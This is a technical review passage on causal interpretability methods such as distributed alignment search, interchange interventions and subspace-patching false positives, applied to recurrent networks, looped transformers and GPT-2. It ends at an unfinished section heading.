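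An experiment on a language model gave the opposite result. It used a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", but adding "not" to both reverses the direction. DAS found a subspace that behaved like a variable for "the first word implies the second", with an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation extracted the identity of a single word with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. So the apparent variable was a pair of stored words that the rest of the network could still compare.

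The same confusion could arise in a loop. A subspace that appears to hold "the node reached after two hops" might instead hold the start node and the two edges from it, which a later iteration would then follow. The network would then be a step or two behind the hypothesis. The first DAS score would not reveal this, but a second rotation, trained to swap the start node alone, would.

### Learning the size of the subspace

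In DAS, the experimenter chooses $k$, the number of coordinates to swap. If $k$ is too small, the swap may move only part of the variable, and if it is too large, the swap may move other variables too. For a state with 1,024 coordinates, trying every value of $k$ would take 1,024 training runs, so researchers usually try a few and may miss the right one.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size together with the rotation. It replaces the zeros and ones in $m$ with values in between. For variable $j$, the mask at coordinate $i$ is

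$$(m_j)_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - b_j}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_{j+1} - i}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $b_j$ and $b_{j+1}$ are learned boundaries. The mask is close to 1 between the boundaries and close to 0 outside them. The temperature $\beta$ sets how sharp the edges are. Early in training the edges are soft, so each coordinate near a boundary mixes base and source values, and gradient descent can tell whether moving the boundary would help. The method then lowers $\beta$ step by step, and for the final evaluation it rounds the mask to zeros and ones.

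Wu, Geiger and their coauthors used distributed alignment search on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt asks the model to say yes only if an amount lies between two prices, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. They compared four algorithms for this task. The first checks the amount against one of the prices, the second checks it against both, and each stores its results as true or false. The third computes the midpoint of the two prices and the amount's distance from it. The fourth stores the two prices as a single interval.

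Alpaca answers 85% of these questions correctly. The two algorithms with limit checks reached an IIA at or above that level, while the other two peaked at about 0.72. A random rotation scored about 0.50 for the first pair and 0.60 for the second, because the swap often should leave the answer unchanged. The second pair still beat the random baseline by about 0.12, so a researcher who hadn't tested a better algorithm could easily mistake a score like 0.72 for partial support.

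### Narrowing down the site with optimal transport

Boundless DAS still needs a site, meaning a layer, a token position and, in a recurrent network, an iteration. Training a rotation at every candidate site is slow. PLOT first finds promising sites by comparing effects on the output.

For each high-level variable, PLOT records how the algorithm's output changes when that variable is swapped on a fixed set of pairs. For each site, it records how the network's output probabilities change when the site is swapped on the same pairs. Call these effect signatures $u_i$ for variable $i$ and $v_j$ for site $j$. PLOT then looks for weights $\Pi_{ij}$ that match variables to sites at the lowest total cost,

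$$\min_{\Pi}\ \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\,\|u_i - v_j\|^2,$$

with limits on how much weight each variable and site receives and an extra term that spreads the weights out a little. This is an optimal transport problem, of the kind used to plan the cheapest way to move goods from suppliers to customers. Because it matches all the variables at once, two variables compete for the same site. PLOT can start with whole layers or iterations, keep the best, and then repeat the matching on smaller parts of the state. It can either swap those parts directly or hand the chosen site to DAS.

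Chang and colleagues tested DAS with and without PLOT on a GRU that adds two 4-bit binary numbers. The GRU reads one pair of bits per iteration, starting with the least significant, and the variables of interest are the three internal carries. Standard DAS trained a rotation at every iteration for each carry and kept the best. This took 54.7 seconds and reached an IIA of 0.991. When PLOT chose the iteration first, DAS reached the same IIA in 15.2 seconds. PLOT's own swaps reached an IIA of 0.936 at best, using the directions along which the states vary most, and 0.792 using blocks of neurons.

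In the run shown in detail, PLOT placed the first carry in the state after the first iteration, the second after the second and the third after the third. We would expect this pattern if each iteration performed one step of addition, but it is weak evidence here because the GRU can't compute a carry before it has read the bits. The same pattern would be much stronger evidence in a looped transformer, which has the whole input from the start and could compute values early.

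PLOT saves more time when there are more sites to search. On multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary language model with 26 layers, DAS took about 510 minutes to search every layer and reached an average IIA of 0.896. When PLOT guided the search, DAS took 25 minutes and reached 0.875. The small drop suggests PLOT sometimes picks a slightly worse layer.

### One rotation or several in a loop

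In a recurrent network, unlike an ordinary one, the experimenter can train a separate rotation for each iteration, train one rotation on all iterations together, or train one on early iterations and test it on later ones.

Separate rotations are the easiest to fit. If they all score well, each iteration's state has a subspace that carries the variable, but the directions may differ from one iteration to the next. A transformer with different weights in every layer could pass the same test. In terms of the earlier condition for one iteration, this supports only the weaker version

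$$\tau_{t+1}(F(h)) = f(\tau_t(h)),$$

in which the map $\tau_t$ from states to variables can change with the iteration $t$.

A shared rotation should support a single $\tau$, but it could score well without one in two ways. First, the shared subspace may be large. Suppose each of six iterations stores the current node in its own two directions. A subspace of 12 directions contains all of them, and swapping the ten that a given iteration doesn't use may not lower the score. We can check for this by testing whether the shared subspace needs more directions than the separate ones do.

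Second, the same directions can encode the same value differently at each iteration. For example, a plane might represent node $v$ of a six-node graph by an angle of $60v$ degrees, plus 60 degrees for every completed iteration. Swaps between two runs at the same iteration would always work. But node 2 after iteration 4 is at 360 degrees, which represents node 3 after iteration 3. Taking base and source states from different iterations would expose this. Grant and colleagues do so when they fit one rotation to states from independently chosen points in their counting sequences.

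The hardest test is to fit the rotation on early iterations and use it unchanged on later ones. If that rotation fails, the next step is to fit a new one on the later iterations. The table shows how the results of the two tests would combine.

| Separate rotations | One shared rotation | Early rotation on later iterations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High throughout | High, with a subspace no larger | High | The same directions hold the variable throughout |
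| High throughout | Low, or high only with a larger subspace | Low | The network keeps the variable but changes the directions |
| High early, low late | Low on late iterations | Low | The network has lost the variable, has finished, or follows another schedule |

A shared rotation could plausibly work, since the block reads every state through the same weights. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* gives related evidence from two looped language models, Huginn and Ouro. For each layer at each iteration, it estimates a matrix that describes how a small change in the state affects a later state, averaged over many prompts. In Huginn, matrices from different iterations had a cosine similarity of 0.9991 when the later state was equally far ahead, and 0.43 when the distances differed by one iteration. In Ouro, the figures were 0.885 and 0.716.

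So the number of iterations between the change and the readout matters a lot. This could complicate DAS, which normally trains on the final answer. A swap after iteration 2 passes through more iterations than a swap after iteration 5, so DAS might learn different directions for the two even if the block does the same thing each time. If a model gives meaningful predictions after every iteration, reading the output a fixed number of iterations after the swap would avoid the problem.

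Rotation matrices learned separately for each iteration may also differ even when they work equally well, because rotating the $k$ directions among themselves leaves the swap unchanged, and several subspaces may pass the same test. Applying the rotation from one iteration at another and measuring IIA is safer than comparing the matrices.

A rotation shared across iterations also has to be applied at corresponding sites. In DR-Loop, the current entity moves along the sequence, so the rotation would have to follow it from position to position. In Ouro, the place within the block matters. On a riddle whose hidden intermediate answer is Italy, the averaged linear map carried that concept from the middle of an iteration to its end, but not from the middle of the second iteration to the middle of the third, although the concept was present at both. Ouro seems to convert its states into a form close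 to output words at the end of each iteration and then encode them again. A rotation fitted at the end of one iteration should therefore be tested at the end of another, not in the middle.

### Looped transformers still lack a DAS study

As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply DAS to a looped transformer. Sesodia and colleagues use linear probes and swap whole vectors. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) uses causal interventions, probes and sparse autoencoders to examine a recurrent model for puzzles such as Sudoku. Sparse autoencoders break a state into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

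Some work comes close. Liang and colleagues found a direction for marking relations as used, and it still worked on later relations than those they used to estimate it, which amounts to a small early-to-late test. But they computed the direction as an average difference between states rather than training it on counterfactual targets. Wu and colleagues did train on target outputs to get the linear maps that steered their graph walkers, but these maps change the state within one run rather than exchanging a variable between two.

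*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) swapped subspaces between inputs in Ouro-1.4B. The candidate variable was the intermediate result of an arithmetic problem, which the model never outputs. Merin built the subspace from the average state for each value of that result. The swap moved the answer in 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random subspace. Merin leaves open whether the model uses the result at that position. DAS might find a more effective subspace, because it selects directions by their effect on the output.

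The state often contains copies of the numbers in the question, and a subspace for their sum can easily overlap with them. Merin's controls guard against this. In 30% of pairs from a separate set of two-step problems, swapping a subspace that included the copied number changed the intermediate result that the model went on to write. After Merin removed the copy's directions, the figure was 2%. DAS could also find the copy instead of the sum if base and source differed in only one of the numbers, because swapping the copy would then produce the right target. If both numbers change independently, swapping the copy and swapping the sum should give different answers.

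Sesodia and colleagues' walkers would be a good first case for DAS because they mostly failed the whole-vector test with different cycles. If the copied vectors contain the current node together with information tied to the source's prompt, DAS might find a subspace that contains only the node, and swapping that subspace should produce the composed node. If the vectors contain only a position in the source's list of edges, no subspace should pass the test on cycles that DAS has not trained on.

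## Counting and copying in GRUs and LSTMs

DAS has had different outcomes on GRUs and LSTMs. Grant and colleagues found that networks trained to count keep a running count in a subspace that researchers can swap between inputs. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat a sequence. The smallest GRUs repeated sequences almost perfectly, but every swap of a linear subspace failed.

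### Rival programs for counting

In the counting task, a network reads demonstration tokens and, after a trigger, gives the same number of responses. Grant and colleagues left the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training but included them in the tests, and they analyzed only networks with more than 99% accuracy. They compared three main programs:

- Up-Down keeps one Count, which rises by one for each demonstration token and falls by one for each response. A Phase variable records whether the trigger has appeared, and the program stops when the Count returns to 0.
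- Up-Up keeps a Demo Count and a Response Count, and stops when they match.
- Context-Distributed keeps no tally. At every token it goes back over the whole sequence, adds one for each demonstration token, subtracts one for each response, and stops when the sum is 0.

A GRU or LSTM can't go back over the sequence, so the main candidate algorithms for these networks are Up-Down and Up-Up. To test which one fits, the researchers paused a base run and a source run, each at an independently chosen random demonstration or response token. They replaced the values in a learned subspace of the base run's state with those from the source run, then let the base run continue. For the GRU, this state was the hidden state, and for the LSTM, it was the network's two state vectors concatenated. They trained DAS on 10,000 of these interventions and computed the scores on 1,000 others.

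Suppose the base run has read one demonstration token and will read one more before the trigger. Without a swap, it gives two responses. The source run has read two demonstration tokens and already given two responses, so its Count is 0 and its Demo Count is 2. Copying the Count into the base run should set its Count to 0. The next demonstration token should raise it to 1, so the run should give one response. Copying the Demo Count should lead to three responses.

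The table gives IIA for two versions of the task. The first has three kinds of demonstration token, all different from the response token, while the second uses a single token for both demonstration and response. The last two columns use a more flexible alignment than DAS's usual rotation.

| Network | Tokens | Count, rotation | Demo Count, rotation | Count, linear map | Demo Count, linear map |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
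| GRU | Different | 0.946 | 0.481 | 0.991 | 0.917 |
| LSTM | Different | 0.993 | 0.542 | 0.993 | 0.985 |
| GRU | Same | 0.370 | 0.250 | 0.991 | 0.974 |
| LSTM | Same | 0.958 | 0.860 | 0.992 | 0.985 |

With different tokens and a rotation, Up-Down scores clearly higher than Up-Up. Up-Up's scores of about a half don't partially support it, because the two programs predict the same output when both runs are still reading demonstrations and the Count therefore equals the Demo Count.

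These swaps test the updates as well as the stored number. A trial is correct only if the network gives every remaining response and then stops, so the later iterations have to update the copied count correctly. The same rotation also has to work for early and late iterations, in both phases. This is good evidence that each iteration performs the same counting step on the same variable. It is less surprising that each iteration performs exactly one step, since the network reads one token per iteration and an Up-Down count has to change by one each time.

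### When one token serves for both phases

When demonstrations and responses use different tokens, the current token indicates whether to add or subtract. When they use the same token, the network has to rely on its memory of the trigger, and the GRU's score for Count drops to 0.370.

Plots of the GRU's states along their two main directions suggest a different method. With different tokens, the state moves along a line during the demonstrations, then back during the responses. With a single token, it jumps back to the start of a parallel line and moves in the same direction again, at a speed that depends on the quantity. Grant and colleagues wrote a program called Increment-Up to describe this. Its response phase always covers a distance of 20, so each response advances by 4 after five demonstrations and by 2 after ten. But with a rotation, this program reached an IIA of only 0.581.

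They then replaced the rotation with any invertible linear map, which, unlike a rotation, lets the Count's directions overlap with the Phase's. The Count's score rose to 0.991, but the Demo Count's rose to 0.974. The Count is the Demo Count minus the Response Count, so a map that can mix variables can probably build one program's variables from the other's. The map doesn't fit every program equally well, since Increment-Up reached only 0.894.

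Limiting the swap to one direction restores some of the contrast. With different tokens, the GRU scores 0.944 for the Count, 0.758 for the Demo Count and 0.834 for the Response Count. With a single token, the scores are 0.68, 0.507 and 0.890, so it is still unclear which program the GRU runs in that case. Grant and colleagues conclude only that an experimenter can recover and control a Count through the linear map, not that the network keeps one as a distinct variable.

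### How exact the count is

In the GRUs trained with different tokens, IIA falls fairly smoothly as the base's and source's counts get larger and as the gap between them grows. If the Count behaved like a symbol in a computer program, swapping 17 for 3 would work as well as swapping 4 for 3. Grant and colleagues therefore call the variable graded, or symbol-like. People show similar size and distance effects when they compare numbers.

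Some of this gradation may come from the measurement. Every sequence that reaches 15 passes through the smaller numbers first, so both the network and the rotation were trained on more examples of small counts, and the errors could come from either.

A small LSTM with a state of 20 numbers matches the algorithm exactly in some respects and only approximately in others. Its state moves along the best single direction for the Count in steps that look like whole numbers. Along the best direction for the Phase, it mostly takes one of two values, but it also varies with the count during the responses. Swaps succeeded in 82.6% of trials along the Count direction and 84.7% along the Phase direction.

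Wider GRUs have higher IIA for the Count, although narrower ones can also solve the task. The researchers suggest that this is because a larger state has more room for perpendicular subspaces, but they did not test this explanation.

How a network encodes a number also depends on what it uses the number for. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) trained GRUs on variants of the task in which the number of responses was the quantity modulo 4 or rounded to a multiple of 3. DAS could align each network with a single numeric variable, but swaps between networks trained on different tasks worked less well. In the original task, swapping four dimensions was enough to transfer a GRU's behavior. This is reassuring because Grant and colleagues had swapped either 16 or 64 dimensions, whichever scored better.

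### Why shallow transformers count differently

Two-layer transformers also solve the counting task, but they keep no running count. Grant and colleagues replaced the entire vector at a response position after the first layer, which in a GRU would transfer the run's entire state. The transformer still gave the base run's answer in 96.4% of trials. DAS for the Count reached an IIA of only 0.11 to 0.13.

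The transformers fit Context-Distributed better. Swapping the value that a single token adds to the sum gave an IIA of 0.88 in transformers without position information and 0.80 in those with it, which could partly read the answer from the tokens' positions. Inserting blank tokens in training broke the link between position and quantity, and the score rose to 0.935.

They also prove that a transformer needs at least $t$ layers to carry a running state to position $t$. The proof assumes that a layer can compute each state only from the state at the previous position, so it does not rule out shortcuts such as summing the whole history. A looped transformer gets extra layers by iterating, so it could in principle keep a running count where a two-layer transformer can't.

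### Counting down to the end of a copy

A network that repeats a sequence must output the right symbols and stop at the right time. In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) trained recurrent networks without gates to read eight symbols and output them two, three or four times. The networks receive no input after the instruction, so their state alone determines when they stop.

States with the same number of tokens left were close together, whatever the original instruction. Their average distance was 0.165 times the distance between states one copy apart. Dräger then fitted a map that takes a state at the end of one copy to the corresponding state with one fewer copy to go. When this map was applied on new sequences, the network stopped one copy early and wrote everything correctly in 94.4% of cases. A map fitted to shuffled targets produced no fully correct outputs.

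This is consistent with a count that falls toward zero, as in Up-Down. But the map changes the whole state, so it does not isolate the count from the stored symbols. Because every sequence has eight symbols, the experiment also can't distinguish a single countdown from two variables, one for copies left and one for the position within a copy. Dräger trained five networks on one to six copies. Four learned the task, and in two of those the states still depended strongly on the original instruction at high counts.

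Linear state-space models, whose state changes by a fixed linear rule, instead time their stop by rotation. The state consists of 64 planes that rotate at different speeds. The planes' effects on the decision to stop mostly cancel during copying and reinforce each other near the end. Rotating each plane by a random angle left the copied symbols intact, but the model stopped at the right time in under 5% of cases.

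### Storing a sequence token by token

Csordás and colleagues studied what information the state holds about the tokens themselves. Their GRUs read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 symbols, followed by a start signal, and then had to repeat the sequence, with each output fed back as the next input.

The simplest high-level model has one variable per position. To test it, the researchers choose a target output and build two inputs from it. If the target is "b d a c" and they are intervening on positions 1 and 3, they randomize those positions in the base, for example "x d y c", and the other positions in the source, for example "b k a m". Replacing the base's first and third variables with the source's should make the network write "b d a c". If the intervention also brought over position 2, the output would contain "k" and the trial would fail.

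They made the swap once, at the end of the input, using a form of DAS that also learns which rotated dimensions belong to which position. They then tried a second high-level model, whose variables are pairs of neighboring tokens. Pairs would help because the network could match its latest output to the first token of a stored pair and then output the second. The table shows how often the whole output was correct after a swap, and includes a third test that doesn't use subspaces.

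| Size of the hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy without a swap | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subspace per token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace per pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Token stored by magnitude | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The largest networks have a separate subspace for each position, and the network with 256 numbers in its hidden state has one for each pair of positions. The two smallest networks failed both subspace tests.

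DAS itself can work on states this small. The researchers also trained GRUs that received no feedback from their own outputs. With states of 64 numbers, these networks passed the pair test in 95% of cases, and with 128 they passed the single-token test every time. So the small networks with feedback probably store the sequence in another form.

### A code based on magnitude

In the largest network, the gates for different parts of the state close sharply at different positions, so each token is stored in its own part of the state. In a network whose state has 64 numbers, all the gates close gradually and at the same time, so each token is added to the state more weakly than the one before.

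Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion representation. Their toy version writes a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_L$ as

$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \gamma^{\,j-1} e(x_j), \qquad \gamma = 0.4,$$

where $e(x)$ is a vector for token $x$. For the sequence "c a c", the state is

$$h = e(c) + 0.4\,e(a) + 0.16\,e(c) = 1.16\,e(c) + 0.4\,e(a).$$

The largest part is $c$, so the network writes "c". It receives that output as its next input and subtracts $e(c)$, which leaves $0.4\,e(a) + 0.16\,e(c)$. Now $a$ is the largest, and subtracting it leaves only the final $c$. With $\gamma$ below 0.5, all later tokens together weigh less than the current one.

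In this code, no linear subspace can represent position 3 alone. The first and third tokens both lie along $e(c)$ and differ only in size, so any swap that changes one also changes the other. In a real GRU, each number in the state can shrink at its own rate, which gives positions somewhat different directions, and a larger state has more dimensions in which to separate them.

The matching intervention replaces a token by adding a scaled difference,

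$$h' = h + s_j \circ \big(E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}\big), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b,$$

where $E$ contains a learned vector for each token, and $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned too. In the toy example, changing the last token to "b" means adding $0.16\,(e(b) - e(c))$. This worked in 83% to 95% of cases, against 21% for a control with $\gamma$ and $\beta$ fixed at 1.

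This intervention differs somewhat from a subspace swap, because the experimenter specifies the current token and its replacement, and the vectors come from training rather than from a source run. It also works on the largest GRUs, which have linear subspaces, so its success alone would not show that a network uses a magnitude code. The case that small networks use one also depends on evidence from their gates and on the failure of subspace swaps.

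Ordinary probes also fail to read this code. In networks with hidden states of 64 numbers, a linear probe recovered the whole sequence in 1% of cases and a small non-linear network in 4%. A new GRU trained to decode the same states recovered 98% when it received its own outputs as input, but only 25% without them. The states contain the sequence, but a decoder has to remove one token from the state before it can read the next.

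### Rotation as well as magnitude

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists the onion code as a counterexample to the claim that networks represent every feature as a linear direction. Later work supports the main finding but changes the details.

In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) studied an LSTM trained to repeat English words, one speech sound (phoneme) at a time. Each phoneme's contribution to the state shrinks with position, as in an onion representation. Its direction also turns, so that the same phoneme's contributions at two distant positions are nearly perpendicular. They call this a spiral and model it with a scale that decays with position and a rotation that grows with it. The table shows how often each method produced the right word after changing one phoneme.

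| Method | Real word to invented word | Invented word to real word | Real word to real word |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DAS, one position | 0.000 | 0.102 | 0.568 |
| DAS, two positions | 0.173 | 0.227 | 0.704 |
| Magnitude | 0.631 | 0.901 | 0.994 |
| Magnitude and rotation | 0.723 | 0.927 | 0.996 |

The rotation helps when the target is an invented word, though the evidence comes from a single network. Adding it to a purely decaying scale raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.72, but adding it to the original onion formula lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.62. Changing only the LSTM's memory cell worked almost as well as changing both the memory cell and the output vector. Changing only the output vector never worked.

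On the same LSTM, single-position DAS scores from 0 to 0.568, depending on whether the target words are real. Many of the invented words contain sound combinations that don't occur in English. When Momeni and colleagues excluded targets with unfamiliar three-phoneme sequences, the spiral's accuracy rose from 0.722 to 0.866. Some failures therefore occur because the decoder is unlikely to produce the target word, even if the edit is right.

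McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a broader family of codes on GRUs that copy, reverse or interleave up to six letters. They replaced the whole state with

$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b,$$

where $f_i$ is a vector for a letter, $r_i$ a vector for its position, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. If $r_i$ is a single number, each letter is simply scaled, as in the toy onion. The decoder still wrote the whole output correctly in over 99% of cases when $r_i$ recorded the position from both ends of the list. For reversal, counting from the right end did nearly as well, but counting from the left gave a poor fit. This is a test of the state as a whole, not a swap of one variable.

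### What a low score rejects

A low IIA for linear subspaces may be evidence against the encoding and not the algorithm. The GRU with 64 numbers in its hidden state writes its tokens in the right order, and the magnitude intervention can change one token without changing the others. Both this GRU and the one with 1,024 numbers fit the high-level model "store a token for each position, then output them in order". A more detailed model would distinguish them, because a network with a subspace for each position could read any token directly, while a network with an onion representation has to read them in order.

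A low score can also mean that the hypothesis has the wrong variables. The GRU with 256 numbers scored 0.18 for single tokens and 0.97 for pairs, both with linear subspaces, so the form of the encoding did not cause the low score. Distinguishing these cases requires testing other variables and other encodings separately. A control network of the same size, like the GRUs without feedback, helps to rule out a failed search.

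A more flexible map can find an alignment where a simpler one fails, but it can also fit competing algorithms. With a more flexible map, the single-token GRU went from fitting neither counting program to fitting both. A theorem shows that, under fairly mild conditions, an unrestricted non-linear map can align almost any network with almost any algorithm. Flexible maps may also produce states that the network never reaches on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) adds a term to DAS training that pulls each swapped state toward natural states with the same variable values.

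The onion formula avoids much of this problem because it specifies in advance how a token's position affects the state. It has only four learned numbers for each entry of the state, plus one vector per token, and the researchers derived it from the gates before fitting it. If a looped transformer failed DAS, researchers would need a similarly specific alternative before concluding that its iterations do not perform the algorithm's steps.

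## False positives from subspace patching

Both high and low scores can mislead, even when the subspace is linear. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that swapping the value along a single direction can change a network's output just as changing a variable would, even though the network doesn't normally use that direction to carry the variable. The paper calls this swap subspace patching, which is the same operation as the distributed interchange intervention in DAS.

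A swap changes the output only if the base and source states differ along the direction and the later computation responds to that difference. A direction that carries the variable meets both conditions, but so can a direction that combines two unrelated parts. One part is disconnected: it varies with the input but can't affect the output. The other is dormant: it is nearly constant on real inputs but would change the output if something moved it. Swapping along the combined direction uses the variation in the disconnected part to move the dormant part.

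### The illusion in three numbers

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The first coordinate is disconnected because the output does not depend on it. The second is dormant because it is always 0, although changing it would change the output. The third carries $x$ to the output.

Now swap along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the disconnected and dormant coordinates equally. If the source input is $x'$, the new state and output are

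$$\tilde h = \left(\frac{x+x'}{2},\ \frac{x'-x}{2},\ x\right), \qquad y = (x'-x) + x = x'.$$

With $x = 1$ and $x' = 3$, the swap turns $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(2, 1, 1)$, and the output is 3. The output equals $x'$ for every pair of inputs, so interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%, even though the third coordinate still holds the base's 1. Swapping the first or second coordinate alone leaves the output at 1.

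DAS selects directions by their effect on the output, so it has no built-in mechanism for excluding such a mixture. An equal mixture of these two parts also has a stronger effect than any other.

### A misleading direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that introduce two people, repeat one of the names and break off just before the other. For example, the model should complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave some milk to" with "Mary". Wang and coauthors had earlier found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name.

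They trained DAS to find one direction for the name's position at each of two sites. The first was inside the multilayer perceptron (MLP) of layer 8, the part of the layer that processes each token position separately. Wang and coauthors had found that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task. The second was the residual stream after layer 8, the vector to which every layer adds its output.

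The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations, which affect the rest of the model only through a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ that turns them into 768 numbers. The matrix's null space, the set of directions that it maps to zero, therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions. These directions are certainly disconnected from the model's output. Every direction in the residual stream affects some later component, so the researchers used the directions that do not affect three heads that pick the name.

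The table shows how much each swap reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong name. The lead is the difference between the two names' scores before the model converts them to probabilities. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name leads on average. The last column shows how often the model switched to the wrong name.

| Swapped part | Reduction in lead | Switched answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
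| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the null-space part takes away most of the MLP direction's effect, although that part can't affect the output by itself. Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect and is similar to the direction to which the name-picking heads are most sensitive (cosine similarity 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions).

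The test sentences used new names, new objects and a new template, so overfitting doesn't explain the result. In another experiment, the researchers used an MLP with random weights to compute the effect of the swap, then added that effect to the real MLP's output. DAS still found a direction, and its effect was larger than before. This suggests that the direction depends more on the MLP's position in the network than on its learned weights.

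They therefore expect similar directions in many MLPs that lie between a component that writes a variable and one that reads it. Such an MLP's hidden activations become correlated with the variable, and $W_{\text{out}}$ can write in the direction that the later component reads. If this is right, looped transformers are probably quite prone to these false positives, because a variable that the hidden state carries from one iteration to the next passes every MLP in the block.

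### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that these results reflect facts about distributed representations, and that the test for illusions can reject a good explanation.

Their first example is the third coordinate of the toy network, which everyone treats as faithful. The direction $(0, 0, 1)$ splits into a null-space part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. With $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, swapping along the full direction gives 5, but swapping along the remainder gives 1.8. The remainder has only 20% of the full direction's effect, so the faithful direction looks like an illusion.

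This figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of about 0.45. A subspace swap normally uses a vector of length 1, and with that length the remainder gives an output of 5. (A footnote in the reply predicts that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic goes the other way.)

Rescaling doesn't fix the test, though. The toy has one output, which responds only to movement along $(0, 2, 1)$, so removing the null-space part turns both the faithful and the illusory direction into that same direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, which is more than the faithful one keeps. The reply is therefore right that null-space removal can't identify the illusion in the toy. The test is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, where $W_{\text{out}}$ responds to as many as 768 independent directions.

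Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that there is no reason to expect a network's states to avoid the null spaces of later weights, so a faithful direction may well have a large null-space part. This seems right, and such a part does not by itself count against a direction. The evidence against the MLP direction is that it loses its effect when its null-space part is removed, and that the whole-MLP swap fails.

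A deeper difficulty is that the roles in the toy depend on the choice of axes, as Makelov and colleagues note themselves. Take the axes

$$d_1 = \frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt2}, \qquad d_2 = \frac{(-1,1,-2)}{\sqrt6}, \qquad d_3 = \frac{(-1,1,1)}{\sqrt3}.$$

The network now writes $x/\sqrt2$ along $d_1$, and the output multiplies it by $\sqrt2$ to recover $x$, so the direction that was illusory is now faithful. The new disconnected direction is $d_2$, whose coordinate varies but has no effect on the output. The new dormant direction is $d_3$, whose coordinate is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Wu and colleagues describe another rotation, in which the network computes $x - x + x$. Swapping either positive copy produces the source's answer, and nothing in the toy network distinguishes one of them as the real copy.

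Makelov and colleagues answer that a similar rotation in a real transformer would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. They think the resulting explanation would be less natural because components often do different jobs. This defense is reasonable for an MLP but weaker for the state passed between iterations, where no component boundary separates one direction from another.

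They also consider whether the MLP contains two real signals for name position that normally cancel. They find this unlikely, partly because the random MLP gave the same result and partly because every MLP along the path would need its own pair of canceling signals. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, since researchers have found whole attention heads whose effects oppose each other.

### How strong the GPT-2 evidence is

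Wu and colleagues also dispute the interpretation of the GPT-2 experiment. The model completes about 92% of these sentences correctly, so they regard a swap that switches 4.2% of answers as a failure to find the variable. In their replication, DAS reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. It reached 48% at the output of layer 8's attention, which suggests that much of the position signal enters there.

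They warn that the lead can shrink by a large percentage without changing the model's answer. If the model gives the correct name a probability of 0.505 and the swap lowers it to 0.5025, the lead falls by about half but the answer stays the same. The warning is fair, but GPT-2's average lead is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. A 46.7% reduction would lower those odds to between 6 and 7 to 1, a substantial effect for one direction in one component. Four heads write the position signal, so we wouldn't expect one component alone to switch many answers.

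Accuracy alone would have been enough to reject this MLP direction, but it doesn't rule out the illusion in general, since the illusory direction in the toy example scores 100%.

A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on factual recall in GPT2-XL, is weaker. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reply that this fits a trivial algorithm, "return the source's answer", and is prone to overfitting. The criticism is convincing, but it doesn't apply to the name-position experiment.

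Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to call a direction that can control the output through an unusual path. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported example as interesting evidence of latent causal structure. That makes sense if we want to know what interventions can make a network do. But a hypothesis about algorithm steps concerns what carries a value from one iteration to the next on ordinary inputs, and we can't learn that from a path that becomes active only after a swap.

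### The same toy in a loop

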